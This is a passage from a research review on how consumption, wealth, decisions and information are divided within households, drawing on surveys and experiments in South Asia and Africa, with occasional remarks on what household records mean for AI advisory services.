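Agreement between versions of a model doesn't prove that any of them is right. A better check needs records of who consumed what within each household, which a small 2004 survey in Bangladesh collected for 1,039 households. Survey teams spent three full days with each family and weighed each person's food. For other goods, they interviewed the household head, asked wives to confirm their husbands' answers, and listed what members used alone or together.

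Bargain, Lacroix and Tiberti (2019), in *Predicting Intra-household allocation and individual poverty*, studied 803 couples from this survey with up to three children. They set aside most of the individual records, estimated resource shares from clothing, and compared these estimates with the shares the teams had observed. The table gives the percentage of each group below $1.25 a day, with the same poverty line for adults and children.

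| Group | If everyone gets an equal share | Observed shares | Shares estimated from clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 36% | 57% | 51% |
| Mothers | 36% | 33% | 33% |
| Fathers | 36% | 8% | 13% |

The estimates are off by 6 points for children and 5 for fathers, compared with 21 and 28 for equal division. They also identify many of the poor children whom a household measure misses. Children who were poor but lived in non-poor households made up 24% of all children by the observed shares and 17% by the estimated shares. Setting a lower poverty line for children, in proportion to the calories they need, reduces all the child poverty rates but doesn't change their order. The rates become 26% with equal division, 35% with the estimated shares and 41% with the observed shares.

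The test favored the model somewhat more than the table suggests. The estimates for mothers and fathers assume that a man's or woman's taste for clothes is the same with and without children. They also start from the observed division in childless couples, which an ordinary survey doesn't provide. The result for children is more convincing, because a simpler version that only separates parents from children didn't use that division and still estimated child poverty at 51%.

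The choice of good also mattered. In an earlier version of the work, *Validating the Collective Model of Household Consumption Using Direct Evidence on Sharing*, Bargain, Lacroix and Tiberti (2018) reported that clothing gave the best fit. Their tests on this survey rejected the common β in most cases, so the simple slope method above has weaker support than the version they validated. The check covers only couples with few children in one country, and only goods that people consume individually.

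### From resource shares to poverty rates

Brown, Calvi and Penglase used their estimated shares to recalculate extreme poverty in Bangladesh. The rate rose from 17% to 27% overall, and from 16% to 52% among women aged 46 and over. The average woman's consumption was close to the household average, but the correction lowered the estimates for older women and children. Later-born children were about 50% more likely to be poor than first-born children, while boys and girls fared about the same.

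Much of the ten-point rise comes from applying an adult's poverty line to small children. When Brown, Calvi and Penglase scaled the line to each person's calorie needs, poverty rose from 9% to 13%, and the proportion of poor people living in non-poor households fell from 58% to 37%. Given the uncertainty in the resource shares, that 37% could be anywhere from 14% to 48%. The calculation also treats all goods as private, although the researchers report that allowing for sharing lowers poverty rates without changing which groups are poorest. It seems safe to say that household data overlook a substantial minority of Bangladesh's poor, but I would put much less weight on any exact percentage.

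### Senegal: almost the same poverty rate, different poor people

A survey can also avoid much of this modelling by asking more people. De Vreyer and Lambert helped design such a survey, conducted in Senegal in 2006–07, and report on it in *Inequality, Poverty and the Intra-Household Allocation of Consumption in Senegal* (2020). Senegalese households average about eight members and often include several wives or married brothers. The survey divided each household into "cells" with partly separate budgets. The head and any dependants without a parent in the household formed one cell, and each wife and her children formed another. Enumerators interviewed several members and recorded what anyone had spent on each cell, as well as what the whole household shared.

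Inequality within households made up 14% of all consumption inequality across the 1,762 households in the analysis, with 18% for non-food spending and 6% for food. De Vreyer and Lambert regard the 14% as a lower bound because they had to assume that people who eat from one dish eat equal amounts and that members of a cell consume equally. They calculate that if every head had kept everything the household did not visibly share, the figure would have been 33%, so the actual inequality was 42% of the possible maximum.

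In Bangladesh, the corresponding estimate for total consumption was 45%, but it is hard to compare with the Senegalese estimate. In the Senegalese estimate, a mother and her child count as equals because they belong to the same cell, while in the Bangladeshi one, a child's smaller consumption counts as inequality even where the child needs less. The two estimates also use different inequality indices.

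In the new survey, 42.8% of people in Senegal were below the national poverty line, compared with 45% in a standard household survey from about a year earlier. The rates were similar because two differences nearly offset each other. Average consumption was 15% higher in the new survey, which lowers poverty, but consumption was also more unequally distributed, which raises it. The Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 100, was 47.1 instead of 38.9, even before any adjustment for inequality within households.

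The higher average suggests that one respondent misses some of what a household buys. The two surveys gave similar results for people living alone and for households with a single cell. The gap was widest in the most complicated households, as one would expect if heads don't see everything that other members buy, though differences in the questionnaires may also have contributed. The cancellation depended on the poverty line. At a lower line, set by the cost of 2,400 calories a day, 16.7% of people were poor in the new survey and 12.5% in the standard one.

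Whether or not it changed the total poverty rate, the household average misclassified individuals. At the national line, 13.4% of poor people lived in households that were not poor on average. Cells headed by a wife or a distant relative were at greater risk than the head's own cell. The average shortfall of these hidden poor was about a third as large as that of poor people in poor households. This counts in favour of household measures, since the people they miss are disproportionately near the line. But a correct national rate is not evidence that an AI system can identify which people are poor.

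### Wealth belongs to people more unevenly than consumption

Although household members share some of what they consume, assets such as titled land and bank accounts belong to particular people. For *Individual Wealth Inequality*, Hasanbasri, Kilic and colleagues used national surveys from 2016 to 2020. Enumerators interviewed adults in private about what they owned, alone or jointly, and what it would sell for. The table compares the Gini index for household wealth per person with the index for wealth held by individual adults, after the researchers had filled in missing values. The last column gives the range across their methods for handling missing and conflicting valuations.

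| Country | Gini, household wealth per person | Gini, individual wealth | Share of wealth inequality within households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 62 | 73 | 26–31% |
| Tanzania | 75 | 84 | 25–34% |
| Malawi | 92 | 94 | 12–14% |
| Ethiopia | 92 | 95 | 9–14% |

Inequality within households was larger in absolute terms in Malawi than in Cambodia. It makes up a smaller share of Malawi's total because the gaps between households there were very large. The low percentages for Malawi and Ethiopia don't mean that couples there own things more equally. Even in the wealthiest fifth of households across the four countries, roughly 20–30% of men and women owned nothing or belonged to the poorest two-fifths of individuals.

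Women are sometimes more likely than men to own property. In Malawi, where some communities pass land down the mother's line, 49% of women and 35% of men said they owned non-residential land, most of it farmland. In Tanzania, women's assets were worth about $1,660 on average and men's $2,220. Some valuations were unreliable. In Ethiopia, 56% of women and 43% of men who owned residential land could not or did not give a price. A man's field may also feed the whole family, so unequal ownership doesn't necessarily mean equally unequal living standards. But who owns a field matters when an adviser suggests selling it or borrowing against it.

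### A gender gap that the household measure cannot show

*Moving from the Household to the Individual* (Vijaya, Lahoti and Swaminathan, 2013) combines ownership with other measures of disadvantage. It uses a 2010 survey of the Indian state of Karnataka to score 11,092 adults on education, living standards, productive assets and empowerment, with each dimension weighted equally. It classes anyone with a deprivation score of at least 30% as poor.

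They then calculated poverty in two ways. The household version treats a family as educated if any adult has finished primary school, and as owning assets if it has a house or farmland. The individual version uses each person's own schooling and whether that person owns any of the property. As a household, Rashid and Nasreen, the invented couple, are deprived in neither respect. But if everything is in Rashid's name, Nasreen as an individual scores 25% for her lack of schooling and 12.5% for owning no house or land, which makes her poor even before water and electricity are counted. Rashid scores zero on both.

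In Karnataka, 22% of women and 21% of men were poor by the household version, compared with 68% of women and 30% of men by the individual version. Comparing male-headed with female-headed households would not have revealed the gap between women and men, because female-headed households were slightly less likely to be poor (23% against 25%).

Part of the 38-point gap comes from the method. The survey asked only women whether they could travel alone or seek health care without permission, and Vijaya and colleagues assumed that no man lacked these freedoms. Without the empowerment questions, the poverty rates were 65% for women and 47% for men, but education then counts for a third of the score and anyone who has not finished primary school is automatically classed as poor. The underlying answers are easier to interpret than either index: 44% of women and 26% of men had not finished primary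 school, and 84% of women and 56% of men owned neither a home nor farmland.

### Does it matter who gets the money? The British child benefit

The studies so far show that members of a household have different amounts. They don't show that the household would behave differently if somebody else controlled the money. The unitary model predicts that it wouldn't. Until the late 1970s, much of Britain's support for children reached families as a tax allowance that increased the father's take-home pay. The government then replaced this allowance with a cash benefit, normally paid to the mother.

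Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, compared family spending before and after the change and found that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's. The result became one of the best-known pieces of evidence against the unitary model.

Julie Hotchkiss re-examined the result in 2005 and found a similar rise in spending on women's clothing relative to men's among couples without children, who received no child benefit. Fashion, prices or women's growing employment might therefore explain that part of the result. Her objection is weaker for the shift towards children's clothing, because childless couples offer no comparison there. Jennifer Ward-Batts returned to the reform in 2008, using records of individual households instead of the original study's group averages, and again rejected income pooling.

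The evidence is still mostly against pooling, but a reform that reaches every family in a country at about the same time leaves no clean comparison group. Trials that choose recipients at random deal with this problem much better.

### Who controls the plot? Burkina Faso

Christopher Udry's *Gender, Agricultural Production, and the Theory of the Household* (1996) tests a different prediction: a household that wastes nothing should treat two similar plots with the same crop alike, whoever controls them. In many farming families in Burkina Faso, husbands and wives control separate plots. Each extra bag of fertiliser on a plot adds less to the harvest than the one before, so if the husband's plot has many bags and the wife's has few, moving one to hers increases the family's total harvest. The spouses could then divide the gain so that both are better off.

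Udry compared plots that the same household planted with the same crop in the same year. Women's plots yielded about 30% less than similar plots that men controlled, which received more labour and fertiliser per acre. He estimated that households lost about 6% of their output by dividing labour and fertiliser this way. If that estimate is right, it is evidence against the collective model as well as the unitary one.

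In later work in the same country, however, Harounan Kazianga and Zaki Wahhaj (2013) found that household heads got higher yields than other members, but that men and women who were not heads did about equally well. They suggest that custom requires the head to spend the income from certain plots on the whole family, which gives the others a reason to work there. Richard Akresh, using a larger survey of the country, found less evidence of waste among households that had suffered poor rains.

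Researchers also dispute what such tests can prove. Brown, Calvi and Penglase note that most rejections of efficiency come from decisions about production, and that Rangel and Thomas (2019) question testing efficiency this way. Brown, Calvi and Penglase's own test, on consumption in Bangladesh, did not reject efficiency. A family might divide its food efficiently but not its fertiliser, so the Burkina Faso results don't by themselves invalidate resource shares estimated from clothes or cereals.

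Unequal treatment of plots matters for farm advice whether or not it is wasteful. Suppose a couple has two one-acre plots and puts 100 kilograms of fertiliser on his and 20 on hers. The household record shows an average of 60 kilograms an acre. If 60 is the recommended amount, an adviser that reads only this record will find nothing to correct, although his plot gets 40 kilograms too much and hers 40 too little.

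## Survey-method studies: who is asked and who is named as head

The invented couple's household record might have been different if Nasreen had answered the enumerator's questions instead of Rashid. Researchers measure this effect by asking several members of a household the same questions, or by changing the questions, and comparing the answers.

### One listed holder, several people who decide

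Farm surveys usually name one "holder" for each farm, the person who supposedly makes its major decisions and is often the household head. In 2016, the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and the Uganda Bureau of Statistics tested a longer set of questions in three districts of eastern Uganda. *Intra-household decision-making in agriculture* (Hillesland, 2017) reports that enumerators first identified the holder in the usual way, then asked who made fourteen kinds of decision, six about land and crops and eight about livestock. Respondents could name more than one person.

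By the usual method, 71% of the 471 holders were men. Answers to the longer questions showed that women made at least one of the decisions, alone or with men, on 86% of farms, and men did so on 78%. Women alone made all the decisions on 19% of farms and men alone on 11%.

The gap between 29% and 86% overstates the problem, because the 86% includes women who decide only when to slaughter a chicken. Figures for individual decisions are more informative. Where the holder was a man, women had a part in choosing crops and inputs on 68% of farms and in financing them on 59%. Permanent investments, such as fences or irrigation, were less common, and women had a part in them on 7% of these farms and men on 21%.

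Women who looked after animals didn't always have authority over them either. Women alone managed the goats, sheep or pigs on 112 farms, but on 20 of those farms, men alone decided which medicines to use. Even a chatbot with a correct record that Nasreen keeps the goats couldn't infer from it whether she can buy medicine for a sick one.

The 86% comes from the holders' own answers. Many men whom an ordinary survey would list as sole manager named a woman when asked about particular tasks. Much of the distortion therefore comes from asking for a single name, and a survey could reduce it without interviewing anyone else.

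### Does a proxy give the same answer?

A proxy respondent answers for another household member. In 318 of the Ugandan households, enumerators separately interviewed a man and a woman, usually a married couple. Hillesland compared what each said about their own part in decisions with what the other said about it. Among the women, 81% said they helped choose crops and inputs, and 79% of the men said the woman in their household did. For decisions about using the harvest, the figures were 88% and 84%. None of the differences across the six land and crop decisions was statistically significant, and Hillesland concluded that the holder gives reasonably unbiased estimates for the farm as a whole.

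The later *Beyond the sex of the holder* (Hillesland, Slavchevska and colleagues, 2020) was less reassuring. It also used Ugandan data from both spouses, and found that male holders often underestimate how much their wives manage. In the earlier figures, the men also reported less involvement by women than the women did on five of the six decisions, though each gap was small enough to be chance.

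Random assignment gives a cleaner test of whether answers depend on who is asked. *Farm Decision Making and Gender*, an experiment in highland Ecuador, randomly assigned farm households to have a man answer, a woman answer, or both answer separately. The three groups of farms should be alike on average, so a large difference in the answers suggests that the choice of respondent affected them. Men were more likely to say they alone were responsible for decisions, and women were more likely to say that they were responsible or that decisions were joint.

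In a survey experiment on labour statistics in Tanzania, published in 2011, Elena Bardasi and colleagues found that proxies reported lower employment among men than the men reported themselves. According to Hillesland's summary, the effect was smaller when the proxy was a spouse. Hillesland also describes an experiment in Uganda by Talip Kilic and Heather Moylan on who owns a household's assets. Asking one person, usually the head or the "most knowledgeable" member, made the gap between men's and women's ownership look wider than asking each member did.

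Proxy answers made men look less active in one study and women look poorer in another. A modeller cannot fix this with a single correction, because the error depends on the subject of the question and on the proxy's relationship to the person they answer for.

### Couples who disagree about who decides

The Demographic and Health Surveys ask wives, and since 2004 husbands too, who usually makes decisions about major household purchases. *Taking Power* (Annan, Donald and colleagues, 2019) compared the answers of 71,274 couples in 23 sub-Saharan African countries. The table gives the percentage of couples with each combination of answers, averaged across countries.

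| | Wife says husband decides | Wife says they decide jointly | Wife says she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Husband says he decides** | 24.5 | 15.8 | 3.4 |
| **Husband says they decide jointly** | 13.6 | 26.4 | 5.0 |
| **Husband says wife decides** | 4.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

47.5% of couples disagree about how much say the wife has in large purchases. In about 24%, the wife reports more say than her husband says she has, and in about 23% she reports less. These differences nearly cancel when the cells are added up, with 57% of wives having a say according to the wives and 56% according to the husbands. Yet in 37% of couples, one spouse says the wife has a say and the other says she has none.

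Individual records can differ greatly even when averages are similar, as with poverty rates, and this may also be true of the first Ugandan comparison. An adviser that looks up a couple's record to find out whom to consult would often get a different answer depending on which partner the enumerator interviewed.

In other places, husbands' and wives' average reports of women's say in decisions also differ. Liaqat, Donald and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Interpretation*, studied 421 farming couples in the Philippines who had received land under a reform programme. On average, 50.2% of couples disagreed about who made a given decision. Women had some say in 60.9% of decisions by their own account and in 46.2% by their husbands'. Twyman, Useche and Deere (2015), in *Gendered Perceptions of Land Ownership and Agricultural Decision-making in Ecuador*, also found that men reported less participation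 by women than their wives did.

In Karnataka, by contrast, some husbands said that their wives took part in decisions and the wives denied it. The finding comes from a survey that asked both spouses in 4,110 rural households the same questions about decisions, as reported in Mongabay India's *Farms turn femme but women still plough through power centres* (2025). In most areas, husbands and wives agreed that men controlled the decisions, including those about farming. The husbands who reported a role for their wives may have given the answer that sounded respectable, or their wives may have discounted their own influence. Either way, adjusting husbands' answers upwards on the assumption that they understate their wives' role would make some of these records worse.

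### What "we decide jointly" can mean

Suppose Rashid and Nasreen both tell an enumerator that they decide jointly about selling goats. "Jointly" could mean that neither would sell without the other's consent, that Rashid asks for Nasreen's opinion and then does as he likes, or that each sells their own animals without asking. An adviser seeking permission to list two goats for sale needs to know which of these is true. Hillesland's figures for decisions by "both men and women" also include farms where a man and a woman decided separately about different plots.

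Researchers and respondents don't always mean the same thing by a "joint" decision. Cole, Ferguson and colleagues (2023), in *How do couples in rural Tanzania make decisions?*, point out that most policy writing assumes that in a joint decision both spouses have an equal say or negotiate. They cite earlier research in which some respondents called a decision joint when they had the final say themselves. In Uganda, *Unpacking Intra-household Decision Making in Agriculture* found that women reported joint decisions more often than men did, while men more often presented themselves as the sole decision maker.

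The Demographic and Health Surveys offer "jointly" as one of a few answers and don't ask what deciding jointly involved. Pro-WEAI, the version of the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index for development projects, goes further. It asks women and men which farm activities they take part in, who normally makes the decisions, how much input they had and how far they could take part. The last question can help distinguish a woman who leaves the ploughing to her husband from one whose husband excludes her. But as Cole and colleagues note, neither survey asks how a decision unfolded or why somebody made it alone.

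When Liaqat and colleagues asked couples who generally made major decisions about their reform land, 56% gave matching answers. When they asked who would make the final decision if the spouses disagreed, and removed "jointly" as an option, 78% did, and most named the husband. Part of that rise may be because people with fewer answers to choose from match more often by chance. Under Philippine law, the husband's decision also prevails in a dispute over a couple's property, so some respondents may have been describing the law.

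Couples were also 20 to 22 percentage points more likely to agree on how a decision was made, such as whether it was discussed and who took part, than on who made it. For instance, both might remember talking about the maize, but the wife might conclude that they had decided together and the husband that he had decided after hearing her out. Asking about specific activities instead of "major" decisions in general did not increase agreement.

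### Error, different understanding or concealment

Ambler, Doss and colleagues (2021), in *He Says, She Says*, used data from Bangladesh to work out why spouses disagree. *Making sense of why spouses disagree in household surveys* explains the reasoning. If the disagreements came from enumerators' mistakes, about as many husbands should overstate their wives' role as understate it. If men and women understood the questions differently, the answers would lean one way, but by a similar amount for every kind of asset and decision. If wives owned things or made decisions that their husbands didn't know about, the gap should be widest for the assets and decisions that are easiest to hide.

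In Bangladesh, women were much more likely to say they owned an asset or made a decision than their husbands were to say so, and couples disagreed most about assets that are easy to hide. Ambler and colleagues conclude that hidden assets and decisions explain at least part of the disagreement. The wife may not be hiding anything on purpose, as her husband may just not have noticed.

The assumption that different understandings would produce the same gap everywhere is weak. Liaqat and colleagues found that Philippine couples informally divided things such as livestock and small electronics between themselves. If Nasreen says she owns goats and Rashid says he does, they may be talking about different goats. Such assets are also easier to hide than a field, so the pattern in Bangladesh could have more than one cause.

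The researchers tested whether couples agree more about activities in which both take part, as they should if disagreement comes from not seeing each other's work. Couples agreed less about these activities, by 12 to 14 points. This is good evidence that separate work isn't the main cause of disagreement in the Philippines. It doesn't rule out deliberate concealment, because one spouse can still secretly sell a sack of a crop they harvested together.

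People may also answer as they think society expects. In an example from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), men may exaggerate their part in growing maize because many people regard it as a man's crop. Spouses might then give different answers even when both know who decides.

Disagreement between spouses can be informative, whatever the cause. Annan and colleagues compared wives who claimed more say than their husbands credited them with to wives who claimed less. Those who claimed more were more likely to own land and to say that they earned more than their husbands. Stunting among young daughters was 4.7 percentage points lower where the wife claimed more say, and 2.3 points lower where she claimed less, than in couples who agreed that the husband decided. But wives who claimed more fared worse on emotional violence.

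Differences between families that the survey did not record may explain some of these correlations. Still, conflicting answers carry information. A developer who deletes every couple whose answers conflict would lose nearly half of this sample, including some of the women for whom a careless message on a shared phone could be most dangerous.

### How well members know one another

Even a proxy who wants to be accurate can report only what they know. Tagat, Kapoor and Kulkarni (2023), in *Private lives*, tested what spouses in 231 couples from two villages in Tamil Nadu, India, knew about each other's preferences. The husband and wife sat apart, and each received tokens worth 50 rupees to spend on eight goods: rice, salt, painkillers, balm, notebooks, pens, soap and toothpaste. Each listed what they intended to buy, placed a final order, and then guessed what their spouse had ordered.

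Among couples who had not seen each other's lists, guesses were wrong by an average of 4.36 rupees per good, a large error when 50 rupees spread over eight goods is 6.25 rupees each. If both the guess and the order added up to 50, spouses assigned about 17 rupees on average, a third of the money, to the wrong goods. Men's guesses were slightly worse than women's (4.56 against 4.17), but the difference could be due to chance.

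For 102 of the couples, chosen at random, the experimenters showed each spouse the other's list before the final order. This reduced the error by about 1.1 rupees for men and 0.9 for women but did not significantly change what they bought. The experiment covered only small purchases on a single day, and it can't show much about deliberate hiding because the spouses would see each other's purchases at the end. Even so, if Rashid told a chatbot what Nasreen wants, the chatbot should treat his answer as a guess.

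Surveys also use parents as proxies for their children. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,003 parents and 2,003 children aged 10 to 17 in the United States and Australia in March and April 2026 for the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a nonprofit. FOSI (2026) reports that 27% of parents said their child had used generative AI in the past week, while 38% of children said they had. If the children are right, a survey that asked only parents would miss more than a quarter of the users. The gap was smaller for scrolling through social media, which 46% of parents and 54% of children reported.

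Children also reported more online schoolwork than parents did. Few children have a reason to hide homework, so some of the gap is probably due to parents not noticing. The children's answers may also contain errors, and FOSI did not weight the sample to match the population. The survey compares two groups, so the 11-point gap doesn't show how many families disagree. As with the African couples, the share that disagree could be higher than 11 percent.

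### What the usual repairs cost

The easiest fix is to compare male-headed with female-headed households, since most surveys already record the head's sex. But this leaves out women who live in households headed by men. In the Ugandan test, 80% of the female holders lived in households headed by a woman without a partner, and another 4% had husbands or partners who were away. The comparison is therefore largely between farms with and without a resident husband, which may also differ in labour and income.

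In the Ugandan data, women helped choose crops and inputs on 74% of all farms. Men were the holders on 71% of farms, and women helped make these choices on 68% of those, or 48% of all farms. So on about two-thirds of the farms where a woman helped choose, the usual method would have listed a man as the holder and missed her. Developers who check an AI model for gender bias by splitting the data by the sex of the household head also miss such women.

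A better and still inexpensive fix is to ask who manages each crop or plot and who manages each type of livestock, the two questions Hillesland recommends as a minimum. In the Ugandan test, whoever managed the crops usually made the other decisions about them. But her report cites research in Nigeria and Malawi, where men were more likely to control the harvest alone even when couples had managed the crop together. A service that advises on both planting and selling would need to ask about each.

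Interviewing both spouses costs more, and often only one is available, as in 147 of the 570 Philippine households. If the missing spouses tend to be away for work, the remaining couples will under-represent families split by migration, where the person running the farm is most likely to differ from the person named on the record.

A second interview may still leave someone out. Enumerators in Uganda were told to choose the oldest wife if a holder had several at home. In the polygynous households that Cole and colleagues visited in Tanzania, the husband decided which wife would take part. In Nepal, where couples often live with extended families, Ambler and colleagues found that people disagree about other relatives' roles as well as the wife's.

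Private interviews keep spouses from hearing each other's answers. The Ugandan teams interviewed nearly all respondents privately by sending two enumerators, ideally a man and a woman, who first listed the household members and plots with both spouses present and then interviewed the spouses separately. This doubles the staff at each visit. The enumerator can still influence the answers. In the Philippines, women were somewhat more likely to name their husbands as decision makers when they spoke to a female enumerator. Spouses interviewed separately can also understand "jointly" differently.

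Enumerators need training for this work. The same questions produced unusable results in Indonesia, where a poor translation confused the enumerators and some interviews were so short that Hillesland suspected falsified data. Unlike many of the Ugandan enumerators, none of the Indonesian ones had worked on a gender survey before, and Hillesland thought a full day of training would probably have helped.

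Even when both interviews go well, somebody has to decide how to record conflicting answers. In the African data, 38% of wives count as having a say in large purchases if both spouses must report it, and 75% do if one spouse's report is enough. Anyone designing a database with a single "decision maker" field has to choose such a rule, and an AI system that reads only that field cannot determine which rule was used.

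## Experiments that inform one spouse or both

Suppose the chatbot tells Nasreen that a goat needs medicine today because it has stopped eating, but Rashid keeps the money. The advice helps only if Nasreen passes it on, Rashid believes it and he pays. A service that counts this household as "reached" assumes all three. Farm advisers often do the reverse, talking to the husband and expecting his wife to hear about it.

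Researchers can't test either assumption well with ordinary surveys, because they seldom know what each spouse has heard. In an experiment, they can randomly choose who hears something, then check what the other spouse knows or does.

### When neither spouse gains by hiding anything

In *Learning in the Household*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) had 400 married couples in Chennai, India, play a guessing game. The players guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red, a number between 4 and 16. Each round offered two sets of evidence. Each set consisted of one, five or nine draws from the urn, with the ball put back after each draw.

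The researchers picked one guess at random and paid 210 rupees for it, less 30 rupees for each ball of error. The spouses split the money equally no matter who made the guess, so neither could gain by withholding evidence or ignoring it. The stakes were substantial for people who earned 357 rupees a day on average.

In the control rounds, each person drew both sets alone. In the other rounds, each spouse drew one set. The couple then talked face to face for as long as they liked and agreed on a joint guess. Afterward, each spouse made a final guess that the other never saw.

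Husbands gave much less weight to their wives' draws than to their own. When a husband drew the second set himself, each red ball beyond the number of white ones raised his guess by 0.54 balls. When his wife drew it, each raised his guess by 0.29, or 46% less. For a set of four red balls and one white, he would raise his guess by about 1.6 balls if he had drawn it and by 0.9 if she had. Wives gave their husbands' draws only 10% less weight than their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

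Husbands might overlook their wives' draws because the wives didn't mention them, because the husbands didn't ask, or because they doubted what they heard. To test these explanations, the experimenter in some rounds told each spouse exactly what the other had drawn, such as three red balls and two white, so husbands no longer depended on their wives' willingness to speak, memory or honesty. Husbands still gave their wives' draws 83% less weight than their own, compared with about 60% less when the couple only talked. (Both figures adjust for the order of the rounds, which the 46% does not.) Doubts about the wives' skill can't explain this either, because drawing balls takes none. Men and women did equally well when playing alone, and husbands correctly believed that their wives were as good at the game as they were.

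Ignoring this evidence cost both spouses money. When a wife made an extra draw, the expected earnings from her husband's guess rose by 85% less than when he made the extra draw himself.

The researchers also compared the couples with 500 people who had played the same game with strangers. Men and women both gave a stranger's draws about half the weight of their own. Husbands gave their wives' draws about the same weight as men gave a stranger's, but wives gave their husbands' draws more weight than women gave a stranger's, so marriage seems to have changed the women's behaviour more than the men's.

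The joint guesses showed no such bias. On average, couples gave husbands' and wives' draws equal weight. But they relied more on both spouses' draws when the experimenter had announced them, so some evidence was lost in conversation. Only half of the participants repeated the joint guess when they guessed privately. A husband could accept a compromise that used his wife's evidence and then return to his own view, which matters if he later acts alone.

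Neither spouse has special expertise in guessing the contents of an urn. Conlon and colleagues cite a later experiment by Mustafi that again found imperfect sharing in this game but better sharing on subjects associated with men or women. Rashid might therefore listen more closely to Nasreen about goats, which she looks after, than about coloured balls.

### When the news bears on a disagreement

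The urn game gave both spouses the same goal, but spouses often differ on how many children they want. *Maternal Mortality Risk and Spousal Differences in the Demand for Children* (Ashraf, Field and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial on this subject in poor districts of Lusaka, Zambia. A Zambian woman's lifetime risk of dying in childbirth was 1 in 59. In an earlier survey in those districts, 85% of wives and 74% of husbands knew that older mothers face a higher risk, and the husbands wanted slightly more children than the wives did.

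In 2015 and 2016, 562 couples attended weekend meetings, with husbands and wives in separate rooms. Everyone heard about contraception. In one randomly chosen group of couples, the husband's session also covered the risks of pregnancy and childbirth. In another, the wife's session did, and in the control group, neither did. The organisers didn't tell participants what their spouse would hear.

About a year later, interviewers tested how well each spouse could identify risk factors such as closely spaced births. The table gives the difference from the control group in standard deviations, averaged over six questions.

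| Who heard about the risks | Husbands' knowledge | Wives' knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Wife | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Husbands learned only when they heard the material themselves. Wives seem to have learned whichever spouse heard it, but the evidence that they learned from their husbands is weaker. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as 0.08 about one time in ten, and the difference was even less certain when the researchers added questions about how likely complications were.

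On that broader measure, husbands of informed wives rated the risks slightly lower than husbands in the control group. They were also more likely to say their wives had tried to persuade them to use contraception. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that these men saw the warnings as a bargaining tactic and overcorrected.

They explain this with a model in which a husband who wants more children than his wife does can compensate her with money or gifts. She then gains by making pregnancy sound dangerous whether or not it is, so he learns nothing from her warning. But if he reports a danger, she will expect more compensation, so she has less reason to suspect him of exaggerating.

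Some of the results fit this account. When the husband wanted another child as soon as possible, informing his wife did not reduce births and pregnancies. When he wanted no more children, informing her worked about as well as informing him. Husbands also learned about birth spacing from a female instructor, which counts against the idea that they simply ignored women. But these comparisons split the couples into small groups, and several of the differences could be due to chance. The Chennai game also shows that husbands can discount what their wives know even when the couple's interests do not conflict. Ashraf and colleagues regard the two explanations as complementary.

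Informing the wife may have reduced pregnancies even though her husband learned nothing. At the follow-up, 12% of wives in the control group were pregnant. The rate was about 5 percentage points lower where the husband had been told about the risks and 4 points lower where the wife had, though the evidence for the second reduction is weak. Women have some control over contraception and can act on a warning themselves.

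But the husbands of informed wives were 13 percentage points less likely to report having given them a gift in the past month (49% of husbands in the control group did), and the average value of gifts fell by 40%. An adviser that tracked only pregnancies would miss this loss.

### Who can use farm advice

Farm advice has to reach somebody with the authority to use it. In *Gendered networks and demand for an agricultural technology in India*, Gulati, Magnan and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters which spouse knows someone with experience of a new technique. They studied laser land levelling, in which a tractor drags a laser-guided bucket across a field to flatten it so that irrigation needs less water.

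People with adventurous friends may be adventurous themselves, so simply comparing farmers who have different friends would be misleading. The researchers therefore made it partly a matter of luck whether a farmer's friends had tried the service. In 2011, farmers in 24 villages of eastern Uttar Pradesh stated how much they would pay for it, in an auction where they did not compete with one another, and a lottery then helped determine who received it. An earlier version of the study, *Information Networks among Women and Men*, by Magnan, Spielman and colleagues, explains how the team mapped these friendships. Men and women used a photo directory to pick out the households with whom they discussed farming. The team obtained complete data from the main female decision maker in 351 households headed by men, and most of these women were the head's wife.

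*How gendered is farm technology adoption*, by Gulati, Magnan and colleagues, reports that households were willing to pay about 88 rupees more if the man knew somebody who had used the service, but about 65 rupees less if the woman did. Men responded mainly to farmers who had saved water and diesel, while women responded mainly to farmers who had saved little. The women's caution may have been justified, since it mattered most where the family had little to gain, and typical savings were only about 350 rupees an acre in the first year.

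A woman's contacts affected the household's demand only if she said that the men valued her opinion on farming. Women in about 64% of households said this.

That comparison is weaker than the rest of the study because the lottery could not determine in which families men listen to women. Those families may also differ in wealth or in how much farm work the women do. The interpretation of women's influence has also changed. In the earlier version, Magnan and colleagues suggested using women's networks to promote the technology, but the later analysis found that these networks reduced demand. It is easier to rely on the simpler finding that, in nearly a third of households, only one spouse heard from somebody who had used the service.

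Advice doesn't need to pass between spouses if the person who receives it can act alone. *Empowering women through targeting information or role models* (Lecoutere, Spielman and Van Campenhout, 2023) reports a trial with 3,330 maize-farming households in eastern Uganda, each headed by one man and one woman. Enumerators showed a ten-minute video on a tablet to the man alone, the woman alone or both together, chosen at random. They showed it once before planting and again around planting time. The video covered plant spacing, seed, fertiliser and the control of striga, a parasitic weed.

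Which spouse watched the video affected who later knew the recommended spacing. When only the man watched, 26% of men and under 13% of women knew it, compared with 14% of men and over 19% of women when only the woman watched. Switching the viewer from the man to the woman did not change how often both spouses knew the answers. Every household in this comparison saw the video, so these figures don't establish whether the other spouse learned a little or nothing.

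When only the woman had watched, she alone decided how to fight striga on 20% of the household's maize plots, compared with 11% when only the man had watched. The average yield on plots that women managed more than doubled from 59 kilograms an acre, while yields on other plots did not change significantly.

That starting figure looks very low, since a study of Ugandan farms found yields of 270 to 995 kilograms an acre. The 59-kilogram figure probably includes households in which no woman managed a maize plot, counted as zero. If so, part of the increase came from women taking over plots, and the video did not necessarily double the yield of a given field. Women also spent 1.4 more days preparing fields and 3.3 more days weeding over the season.

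When both spouses watched the video, joint decisions to use organic fertiliser were more than twice as common as when the man watched alone, and men made fewer decisions by themselves. But yields did not rise on jointly managed plots, and women's own plots no longer showed a gain. Lecoutere and colleagues conclude that the information improved a woman's own harvest only when she alone had it.

Most of these results rely on the women's own reports. Their husbands might have described the same decisions differently, as husbands do in other surveys. Watching a farming video without her husband might also have made a woman more willing to call a decision her own.

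### When both parents know

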